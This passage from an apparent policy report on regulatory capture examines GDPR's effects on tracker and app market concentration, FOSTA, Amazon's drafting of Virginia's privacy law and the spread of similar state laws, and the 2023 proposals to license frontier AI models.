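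|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase. In the first week, Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9% and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%, while the index for the remaining vendors fell by 6.2%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

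Google and Facebook gained market share, but the market shrank and both companies lost websites. The proportion of sites that used Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, and the proportion that used Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

By December the number of vendors per site and the overall index had returned to about their earlier levels. Of the four largest categories, only advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained more concentrated. This recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the law and would probably have kept adding them without it.

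Peukert and colleagues had more data from before the law. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 observations before the GDPR took effect and 12 after, so they could separate a sudden change from an existing trend. The sites' contacts with outside servers fell immediately and then began growing again, but their use of cookies from outside companies stayed lower. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less than the others and so gained market share in advertising and analytics.

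Peukert and colleagues measured what websites sent to American visitors, whom the law often did not cover, while Johnson and colleagues saw what a French visitor would have seen. The agreement between the two studies is therefore good evidence that Google's relative position improved in 2018. However, Peukert and colleagues found larger changes among less popular sites, while Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts among popular ones. Both findings could be right, because Peukert and colleagues measured proportional changes and looked further down the popularity rankings, while Johnson and colleagues counted vendors.

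Trackers in mobile apps show no similar shift. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared the concentration of tracking companies in apps in 2017 and 2020, using an index that runs from 0 to 1. The index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when widely installed apps counted for more. Either the GDPR did not concentrate this market or the effect had disappeared by 2020.

### Apps and venture investment

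The largest estimate of harm to small companies comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, and the number available fell by about a third that year. New releases per quarter fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

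The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so a fall in launches also removes some future successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the fall in launches would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

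Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) answered that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support more recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated ones. On one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, the Play Store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop. Less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue came from Europe, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of the apps.

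Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that a purge by Google would not easily explain. The number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. And of the apps operating just before the law, 29.7% of those that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. But this comparison is ambiguous, because Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules. Developers in six countries outside the EU also withdrew or lost between 37.7% and 50% of their apps in the following year, compared with 42.1% for developers in the EU. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had worldwide effects, but a purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

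The evidence for a decline in new apps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the GDPR removed a third of existing ones. Fewer new apps mean fewer potential competitors for established companies. The figures do not show that any large technology firm gained market share as a result.

Johnson and colleagues cite studies by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell when the GDPR took effect, and that the size of the drop varied with the strictness of national regulators. Lower investment could protect incumbents by leaving start-ups without money, but it could take years to affect market shares, and start-ups outside the EU could still enter.

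### Why websites kept the large vendors

App developers did face the fixed compliance costs cited in the standard argument against regulation. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019, and 85% mentioned administrative burdens, while 48% mentioned additional costs, including legal advice and data protection officers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. All the respondents were still in business, so the survey may understate the costs.

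Small website vendors remained in the market in 2018, but fewer websites used them. Fixed costs do not explain this, because if compliance had been too expensive for small vendors, many would have closed or left Europe. Johnson and colleagues found that the largest vendor to disappear from the mainly European sites in their sample had served only 101 of them. Over the whole period, vendors that left accounted for about 2% of the original links between sites and vendors, and new vendors added about as many.

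Economists had also predicted that people would consent more readily to companies they know, which would favor large firms. A website that had to list its vendors for visitors might then remove the unfamiliar ones. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used a consent or cookie-notice tool with sites that did not. Concentration rose by 19.8% on the first group and 16.5% on the second, and by 25 points of the index on both. The similarity is not surprising, since a survey of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 found none that named its vendors on the first consent screen. Visitors' preferences could matter more if websites followed the consent rules. The test also leaves out the consent that Google and Facebook obtain on their own services, where familiarity might help them most.

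Websites' choices of vendors fit the evidence better. A website that shares liability for its vendors has reason to use fewer of them and to prefer those it trusts to comply. Concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 5.6% among the others, as one would expect if legal risk was the reason. Websites may also have kept Google because its products earned them more money. In 2018, Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's shared system for passing on consent choices, which made both companies harder to use, but websites kept Google anyway.

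Weak enforcement is the hardest of these explanations to test. National authorities repeatedly criticised practices in the web advertising business but issued no fines there until the end of 2020. In a survey by the EU's central privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Websites kept loading cookies before visitors consented. Strict enforcement against the largest companies' own use of data might have weakened them, and they benefited from its absence. But small vendors also escaped fines, so weak enforcement does not explain why Google did better than they did.

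Stricter enforcement against websites might have strengthened the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues looked at two later events that made penalties seem more likely, a revision of the industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Both times, websites dropped vendors and concentration increased. This suggests the recovery in late 2018 happened partly because websites had stopped worrying about the law.

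### The market for consent tools

Compliance also created business for new companies. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) counted fewer than 20 companies offering consent tools before the GDPR. Iubenda led this small market in Europe but quickly lost its lead to two new entrants, Cookiebot and OneTrust. OneTrust now leads worldwide with a 27.6% share.

Google entered the market in 2020 with a tool called Funding Choices. In the latest count, from December 2023, Google ranked second worldwide with a 16.1% share, although it had only 7.4% in a sample of long-established European websites. Specialist firms, which had started two years before Google, still held most of the market in that count.

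### Later fines and proposed amendments

Enforcement against large firms became stronger after 2020. The French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020 for their use of cookies, and it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. It fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000. Johnson and colleagues describe these as GDPR penalties, but the authority imposed them under French cookie rules that implement a separate EU directive.

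By April 2022, 1,054 decisions under the GDPR had imposed more than €1.6 billion in fines, according to a tracker that Janßen and colleagues cite. The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021. It fined WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, both over transfers of data outside the EU. These penalties make it harder to argue that the authorities spare the largest companies. None of the concentration studies described above covers the years when the Irish authority issued the largest fines.

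In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they process data, unless the processing is likely to be high-risk. The existing exemption covers only organisations with fewer than 250 employees and has wide exceptions. The change would lower a fixed cost for small and medium-sized firms without changing the duties of the largest.

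The Commission proposed broader changes in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package, including a narrower definition of personal data and clearer permission to train AI systems on personal data without consent. The largest firms would benefit from these changes, as would other firms. Technology companies had asked for a narrower definition in 2012 and 2013, which is a reason to investigate whether they influenced the proposal. Calling it corrosive capture would require evidence of that influence and of harm to the public.

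### How far the evidence reaches

The website studies end about six months after the law took effect, and Johnson and colleagues have only one observation from before it. Their results are most reliable for the first weeks, which is too soon for competitors to adapt or new companies to start. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes from this research that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged. But the 17% increase in concentration it cites is for a single week, and most of it had disappeared by December.

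Researchers also lack a good comparison group. American websites with European visitors had to comply, and Peukert and colleagues found changes even at non-EU sites that served non-EU visitors, so they had to compare the same websites before and after the law. A sharp break in the last week of May 2018 is convincing evidence of an effect, but a difference six months later could have many other causes.

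The concentration of links between websites and vendors is an imperfect guide to economic power. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) found that Google and Facebook had 31% of tracking coverage across websites and apps, when they received an estimated 72% of American spending on digital advertising. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, but they cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of company filings suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than the European digital advertising market in 2018. This is consistent with entrenchment, but both companies had been growing for years.

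It is also unclear whether fewer trackers are better or worse for the public. Someone who worries about how many companies hold their data might prefer a concentrated market, while someone who fears a single detailed profile would prefer a fragmented one. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) describes the same problem in Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. The plan would have restricted tracking by other companies, which worried rival advertising firms that depended on those cookies.

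The estimates of economic harm leave out most of the benefits the law was meant to provide. Janßen and colleagues say that their estimate of a 32% loss of consumer surplus does not count privacy gains that users fail to notice or value. Their data suggest some gains. About half of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission before the GDPR, compared with 44% afterwards, though part of this decline continued an earlier trend. A loss of competition alone does not show whether the law did more harm than good.

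### Entrenchment from a law the firms opposed

The GDPR shows that a uniform rule can improve the relative position of large firms that lobbied against it. Google gained market share in web advertising for at least some months, mainly because websites facing new legal risks kept the vendor they already relied on. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standards, because lobbying records show that the companies asked for weaker duties. It would be wrong to infer from their market share after 2018 that they had wanted the law.

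Google's opposition to the GDPR was also consistent with its interests, because it lost websites even as its market share rose. Similarly, the large firm in the earlier hypothetical example loses a competitor but still ends up with less profit. Opposition from the largest companies is therefore not good evidence that a law will reduce their market power. Critics who supported the GDPR because Google and Facebook disliked it were right that both companies would lose business, but many of their smaller competitors lost more.

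## US internet laws that large platforms supported or helped to draft

The large technology firms lobbied against the GDPR, but in the United States they supported two internet laws that critics also attribute to capture. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which Congress passed in 2018, made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking. Its critics said that only large companies could cope with it. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021, which Amazon drafted, gave residents some rights over their personal data. Its critics make the opposite complaint, that it requires almost nothing of large companies.

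### How the platforms came to support FOSTA

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2017 senators proposed the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would create an exception for sex trafficking. The House of Representatives' own bill, FOSTA, gave the final law its name. According to Gizmodo, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter at first opposed SESTA through a trade group, the Internet Association. Pressman and Lashinsky explained in *Data Sheet—Mark Zuckerberg's Arguments Are Wearing Thin* (2017) that the companies feared a less open internet and many lawsuits.

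On 3 November 2017 the Internet Association dropped its opposition to the Senate's online sex trafficking bill and supported it. It had worked with Senate staff to obtain what it saw as important changes to the wording, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Internet Companies Drop Opposition To Bill Targeting Online Sex Trafficking*, a reposted news story. Four days later Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, endorsed the bill in a post that TheBlaze quoted in *Facebook and other tech companies reverse course, decide to back Senate bill* (2017). She wrote that it would allow platforms to fight trafficking and let victims seek justice against companies that did not. The Verge (2017) reported that Google was more reserved. In December the association also backed an amended version of the House bill in its *Statement In Support* (2017).

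Other parts of the industry continued to oppose the bill. Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* describes Engine, which represents start-ups, and the trade group NetChoice as trying to stop or weaken it. The split was not simply between large and small companies, since *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, lists Amazon, Google and Meta among NetChoice's members.

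One critic told The Verge that the bill would create rules "that only the largest companies can really navigate". This worry was plausible because a company that hosts users' posts can reduce its legal risk by employing moderators and lawyers, and Facebook already employed both. A small site would have to hire them or stop hosting posts that might make it liable, and FOSTA has no exemption for small sites.

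### What happened after FOSTA passed

Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its personal ads in March 2018, within days of the Senate vote, saying that it could not take the legal risk. FOSTA's effect on the rest of the online sex advertising market is harder to isolate, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the market's largest site, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the seizure and the law together led many operators to move their sites abroad. Backpage's users moved to various other sites.

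FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or if its operator recklessly disregards a contribution to sex trafficking. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new offence once, against the operator of CityXGuide, according to Filter's *Federal Watchdog*. Reason reported that five of the six prosecutions of commercial sex sites begun after FOSTA passed did not use it. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes worked well. GAO found only one lawsuit seeking damages under the new provision, and a court dismissed it.

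FOSTA had effects beyond its few prosecutions. Craigslist responded to the law before anyone had been prosecuted under it, much as websites dropped vendors when the GDPR took effect, before any regulator had fined them. GAO also reported that investigators found it harder to gather evidence after sites moved abroad and sellers turned to social media. But none of this shows that Facebook or any other large platform gained users or revenue at the expense of small sites.

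### Whether FOSTA was an entry barrier

The order of events favours a more innocent explanation, that the large platforms accepted a bill they could not stop. They had opposed it for months. The Benton Institute's *Major tech-industry group drops opposition to sex trafficking bill* notes that the Internet Association reversed its position days after a hostile Congress questioned technology companies about Russian propaganda advertisements. Both of California's senators endorsed the bill on the day of the reversal, although some observers had expected pressure from the state's internet companies to sway them.

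The negotiations over wording also count against the entry-barrier account. The companies had objected to the risk of lawsuits, so they presumably asked for less liability, which would have helped small websites too. Facebook was more enthusiastic than it needed to be to show acceptance, but one would also expect that from a company trying to repair its reputation in Congress.

Some of the bill's earliest corporate supporters had a clearer reason to raise a rival's costs. C-Fam, an advocacy group that favoured the bill, reports that Oracle, IBM, Disney and Hewlett Packard backed it before the Internet Association did. These companies depended much less on users' posts than Google did, and Oracle was an old rival of Google's. Oracle's support fits Salop and Scheffman's model at least as well as Facebook's does, except that the firm facing higher costs was the dominant one. There is no direct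 evidence of either Oracle's or Facebook's motive, so the charge of entry-barrier capture remains unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standards.

### Amazon's draft in Virginia

The evidence about the Virginia privacy law is much better. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) drew on hundreds of internal Amazon documents and more than 70 interviews. The bill's sponsor, state senator David Marsden, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted it. He said Meade Spotts, a contract lobbyist for the company, had given him the text. Marsden had previously helped pass another bill drafted by Amazon, which allowed small automated vehicles to carry parcels from delivery trucks to homes. According to Zeng and colleagues, he introduced the privacy bill on 20 January 2021 and both chambers had passed it by 2 March.

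Amazon also referred Marsden to an expert, Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group that Amazon helped to fund and described as neutral. Marsden knew about the funding, and he called Gray his "phone-a-friend" for legislators with questions. Gray told Reuters that her organisation was independent and had more than 200 donors. After the law passed, she joined a ten-member committee that advised on implementing it. The committee had no members from consumer or privacy groups, according to The Markup's *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022).

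Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. The increase is weaker evidence of influence over the privacy law than the draft is, because Amazon had other business with the state. It had chosen Virginia for its second headquarters, and the legislature had approved $750 million in incentives. Amazon did not comment to Reuters on the drafting. It said it supported the law because the law gave businesses certainty and protected consumers' data.

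### What the law leaves out

Individuals cannot sue a company for breaking the Virginia law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a violation may go unpunished if that office lacks the staff or the will to pursue it. The law lets companies use people's internet searches to build marketing profiles, and it lets them collect and analyse smart-speaker recordings without consent. Amazon sells smart speakers and uses the recordings to develop its Alexa voice assistant.

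In *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), Color of Change, a campaign group that wants stricter laws, objects most to what the laws backed by large platforms permit by default. Under these laws, companies may collect any data they disclose in a privacy policy, which few people read, and may track people for advertising until they opt out.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, has argued against private lawsuits, saying that the cost of litigation over honest mistakes could force companies of any size to close. If so, a right to sue could itself become a barrier to entry, but legislators could limit suits to large companies or cap damages instead of abolishing the right.

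### California's privacy law

California's privacy law began as a proposed ballot initiative, which campaigners withdrew in 2018 in return for legislators passing a statute. Amazon opposed the bill. "We strongly prefer no regulation," it wrote in an internal policy update, adding that if regulation became inevitable, it would seek amendments to narrow it. Amazon admitted in a later document that the law had caught it by surprise. In 2020 voters approved a second initiative that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it.

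| | Virginia, 2021 | California, 2018 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Amazon's draft | Ballot initiatives |
| How people refuse tracking | Opt out with each company | Opt out everywhere through a browser setting |
| Lawsuits by individuals | None | Only over data breaches |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Dedicated agency that can also make rules |

The laws differ less than their origins suggest. California's also relies mainly on people opting out, and it does not let them sue over most violations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and another advocacy group graded 14 state laws. California's received the highest grade, a B+, and nearly half of the others failed, according to EPIC's *State Laws are Failing to Protect Privacy* (2024).

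Enforcement also depends on money and commitment. Null (2026) argues in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* that Texas has become one of the country's leading privacy enforcers despite a relatively weak law, because its attorney general has a large budget and wants to use it. California's agency has also brought repeated cases. A law without a private right to sue can therefore still constrain large companies, but only while officials choose to enforce it.

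After 2018 the companies resisted further rules in California. Amazon undermined three attempts to limit the use of voice recordings, according to Reuters. One such bill passed the state Assembly 63–0 in 2021, but its sponsor withdrew it after a committee chairman told him that technology firms objected. The companies also began promoting weaker laws in other states.

### How the Virginia model spread

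The clearest link between California's law and the weaker ones comes from Utah. In late 2019, a lawyer who represented technology companies in California called Kirk Cullimore, a Utah state senator. The lawyer complained that his clients found California's law burdensome, suggested that Utah pass a business-friendly law, and sent some wording. Cullimore told The Markup that he introduced the bill as the lawyer had suggested. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, helped revise the bill before it became law in 2022.

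By April 2021, 14 of 20 state privacy proposals followed Virginia's framework or a weaker one, according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021). The Internet Association, a trade group, urged Minnesota to "mirror" Virginia's law, and TechNet, another trade group, told Vermont to learn from Virginia and not follow California. The Markup later counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two industry groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills.

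The sponsors of similar bills in Illinois and Kentucky said they had not consulted the industry, and that they and legislative staff had looked to other states for ideas. A company that writes one influential law can therefore affect states where it never lobbies. Color of Change attributes privacy laws in 17 states to industry drafting, but there is direct evidence of companies supplying text in far fewer.

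The companies also opposed stronger alternatives. In 2020, Bob Duff, the majority leader of the Connecticut Senate, introduced a bill that would have let individuals sue. He said that at the hearing he faced every lobbyist he had ever known in the state capital. The bill failed, as did his revised version in 2021. The law that Connecticut passed in 2022 closely resembled Virginia's, and its sponsor had worked out a compromise with the State Privacy and Security Coalition. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, supported it only to prevent a weaker law.

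Hospitals, health insurers, car makers and retailers joined the technology companies in opposing Duff's 2021 privacy bill. The technology companies, which had split over FOSTA, united against privacy regulation, as Moss and Carpenter's account of corrosive capture predicts.

### Useful expertise or corrosive capture

Marsden defends the Virginia law as a compromise. He told Reuters that consumers had no such protection before, and that businesses did whatever they wanted because they did not know the rules. He told The Markup that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything", and that privacy groups had been asleep. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia attorney who advises the National Consumer Law Center, replied that nobody had consulted consumer advocates and that they heard about the bill only shortly before it passed. Both accounts can be true, since the bill passed in six weeks and outsiders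 had little time to respond.

Marsden may have accepted Amazon's draft because state legislators have few staff and companies understand how they handle data better than anyone else does. But that does not explain why the industry asked for different laws in different states. According to Color of Change, Daniel Zolnikov, a Montana state senator, discovered that lobbyists were pressing him to adopt Utah's weaker model while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. Lobbyists who were simply recommending the best workable rules would have had little reason to recommend weaker ones to Montana.

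The evidence of intent is strong in both Virginia and Connecticut, but it is uncertain how much protection people lost. In Virginia, where Amazon certainly wrote the law, the likely alternative in 2021 was no law at all, so residents may have been better off with Amazon's bill. Connecticut had a stronger bill, but it might have failed even if the industry had offered no substitute. Corrosive capture is still more plausible in these states than entry-barrier capture is for FOSTA.

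Weak laws have not always prevented stronger ones. In 2024, despite industry opposition, Maryland passed a law that limits companies to the data reasonably necessary for the product or service a customer has requested. It also bans the sale of sensitive data. In 2025 Oregon amended its own law to ban the sale of precise location data and of data about children under 16. States can strengthen weak laws only as long as Congress does not preempt them.

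### Federal bills that would override the states

In November 2021, five members of Congress called for a national privacy law after the investigation of Amazon's lobbying (Reuters 2021). House Republicans introduced a bill for one, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. According to *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the bill mainly follows the framework shared by most state laws. Null, who opposes the bill, compares it to the weak laws in Virginia and Kentucky.

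Individuals could not sue under the bill. Regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation, and a company that corrected it and promised in writing not to repeat it would escape liability. The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). This would create a federal ceiling that stops states from setting stricter rules, which some companies also want for AI. The bill might override an Illinois law on biometric data and a Washington law on health data, as well as general privacy laws such as California's, according to Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*.

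The bill would mostly exempt companies with less than $25 million in yearly revenue, unless they earned much of it by selling data. It is therefore unlikely to be a barrier to entry, but it could weaken large companies' duties wherever state law is stricter. At a House hearing in June 2026, supporters called it a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said that it favoured companies over consumers (Grande, *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, 2026). Supporters also presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026).

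Ashkan Soltani, who helped to write California's law, warned in 2021 that the industry was promoting weaker state laws to show Congress that weaker options existed. The SECURE Data Act is consistent with his warning but does not prove it. Its drafters met more than 170 organisations, and they may have chosen the most common state model because it was familiar or because they preferred lighter regulation. Bipartisan bills in 2022 and 2024 included a limited right to sue. Both failed amid disputes over enforcement and preemption, which Zeng and colleagues say industry lobbying intensified.

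## The 2023 proposal to license frontier AI models

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. He asked for a federal agency that could shut down his own company's main work. Congress never enacted the proposal, but it soon became the best-known example of alleged regulatory capture in AI.

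### What the proposals would have required

Altman outlined his plan in reply to Senator John Kennedy (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would audit the results.

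Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the threshold for licensing would be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred to set the threshold by capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said regulation should focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He thought start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify, needed freedom to work, though they would also have to follow some rules. He told another senator that he wanted licences for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, but not for models with the capabilities of those in 2023.

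OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay Altman co-wrote that month, repeats the exemption. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published a blueprint called *Governing AI* on 25 May (Smith, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing agency. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to tell the agency about its tests and meet safety requirements, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* Microsoft also wanted the data centres that run such models to be licensed, and it was already one of the largest companies in that business.

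*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, set out the most detailed version of the proposal. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. The paper described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new drug, in that the developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began. The paper justified the development licence by arguing that a model can do harm before its release, since it may be stolen or the developer may already be using it internally. In February 2023, for instance, Meta offered a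 model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted it on public websites.

Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, and only where other regulation seemed inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also conceded much of the capture argument in advance, writing that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies and that an agency without enough expertise of its own would be easier to capture. They suggested subsidies for small developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, rotation of the agency's staff, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen.

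In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an example of an advanced general-purpose model, so their framework would have applied sooner than Altman's plan.

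| Proposal | Who would need a licence | Small developers and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Developers of future models above a threshold of capability or computing power | No licence below the threshold, but some rules |
| Microsoft's blueprint | Developers of highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | No licence for less capable models |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers of the highest-risk models, to release them and perhaps to train them | No licence for lower-risk models; subsidies for small developers |
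| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | No stated exemption |

Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ computing operations in training as an example threshold, but none of the proposals set a definite threshold or estimated what a licence would cost. Both sides were therefore arguing about a rule before anyone had decided its most important details.

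### The objection from open-source developers and investors

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that the large AI companies wanted a government-protected cartel. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling the technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said the same month that some large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

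Their case is strongest on who may publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. OpenAI keeps its main models on its own servers and sells access to them, so it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, while a developer who has published the weights cannot. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing it until that seems safe. A licence with this condition would forbid open release without changing how OpenAI does business. Exempting less capable models would only delay this, because open models keep improving and would eventually cross a fixed threshold. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had commented on a draft of the paper, argued that such licensing would concentrate power and might make society less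 safe.

Licensing could also exclude competitors that can afford the fixed compliance costs in the standard argument, because an AI agency could refuse or delay their licences, much as the Ohio telephone commission kept out new companies. Unlike the Ohio commission, however, the agency in the AI proposals would have judged each model by its safety, not by whether the market needed another developer.

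Much of the effect of licensing would have depended on who wrote the safety tests. At the hearing, Altman agreed to send Kennedy his proposals for the tests. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to recommend people. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of lawmakers the previous evening and that several said they were impressed. This kind of influence is close to what the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues meant by agenda-setting. A company that helps to choose the tests can choose ones it already passes. Microsoft was also well prepared for the tests, since it had nearly 350 employees working on the governance of new technologies. GeekWire cited that figure when it pointed out that licensing could protect established companies.

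### The objection from critics of corporate power

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies concentrated power in the technology industry. Unlike Andreessen, Whittaker and the institute wanted more regulation of the large firms, but they suspected that the firms were promoting a kind that would change very little. In their view, the firms' power comes from their computing capacity, data and customers, and a safety licence would let them keep all three while giving them official approval. They also objected that warnings about future catastrophes drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

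Whittaker did not see open models as a solution either. In August 2023, she and two colleagues argued that people who build on them still depend on a few large firms for computing power and software tools. Defeating the licensing proposal would therefore not have reduced those firms' market power.

The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson made a similar charge. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson (2023) argued that OpenAI was asking governments to help it keep its hold on the market. She took the exemption for less capable models as evidence that the company opposed regulation in general, whereas Altman had presented it as protection for small developers.

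The text of the proposals partly supports this criticism. Altman said that current models did not need licences, so his plan would have placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023. A high threshold makes it more likely that licensing would have been too weak to matter, and less likely that it would have kept small developers out, at least until their models reached the threshold. Critics who made both charges would have had to specify the period each applied to.

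### Why AI may be unusually exposed to capture

Thomas Metcalf's article *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to regulatory capture. According to the summary in *Law Proofing the Future*, he identifies three features that AI shares with other high-technology industries: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Rapid innovation makes rules obsolete, so regulators must keep asking the companies for advice. Concentrated resources help a few firms organise and pay for lobbying.

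*Law Proofing the Future* argues that an agency could hire good engineers and still not know how companies adjust their systems after release or how customers use them. Companies can then present their own practices as best practice, and competitors with other designs or less money will struggle to comply. But the article's main example, California's 2018 privacy law, looks more like corrosive capture than an attempt to keep competitors out, because lobbyists helped to soften the law and Amazon, at least, had opposed it.

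The R Street Institute argues that intense competition gives AI companies good reason to seek protection. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead since ChatGPT appeared, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Public fear of AI lets companies ask for protection without seeming selfish. Established firms have also already organised politically, whereas entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have nobody to represent them. This argument fits Salop and Scheffman's model, because the leaders have strong rivals whose costs they could raise. But the model assumes that the rule burdens those rivals. Altman's threshold would have exempted small companies, so the companies most exposed would have been the ten close behind the leaders.

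Metcalf's three features, like the motive R Street describes, make capture more likely in general but do not show that it happened in 2023. They are also at least as useful to a company that wants weak rules as to one that wants strict rules, since a company that knows more than its regulator can play down a danger as easily as exaggerate it.

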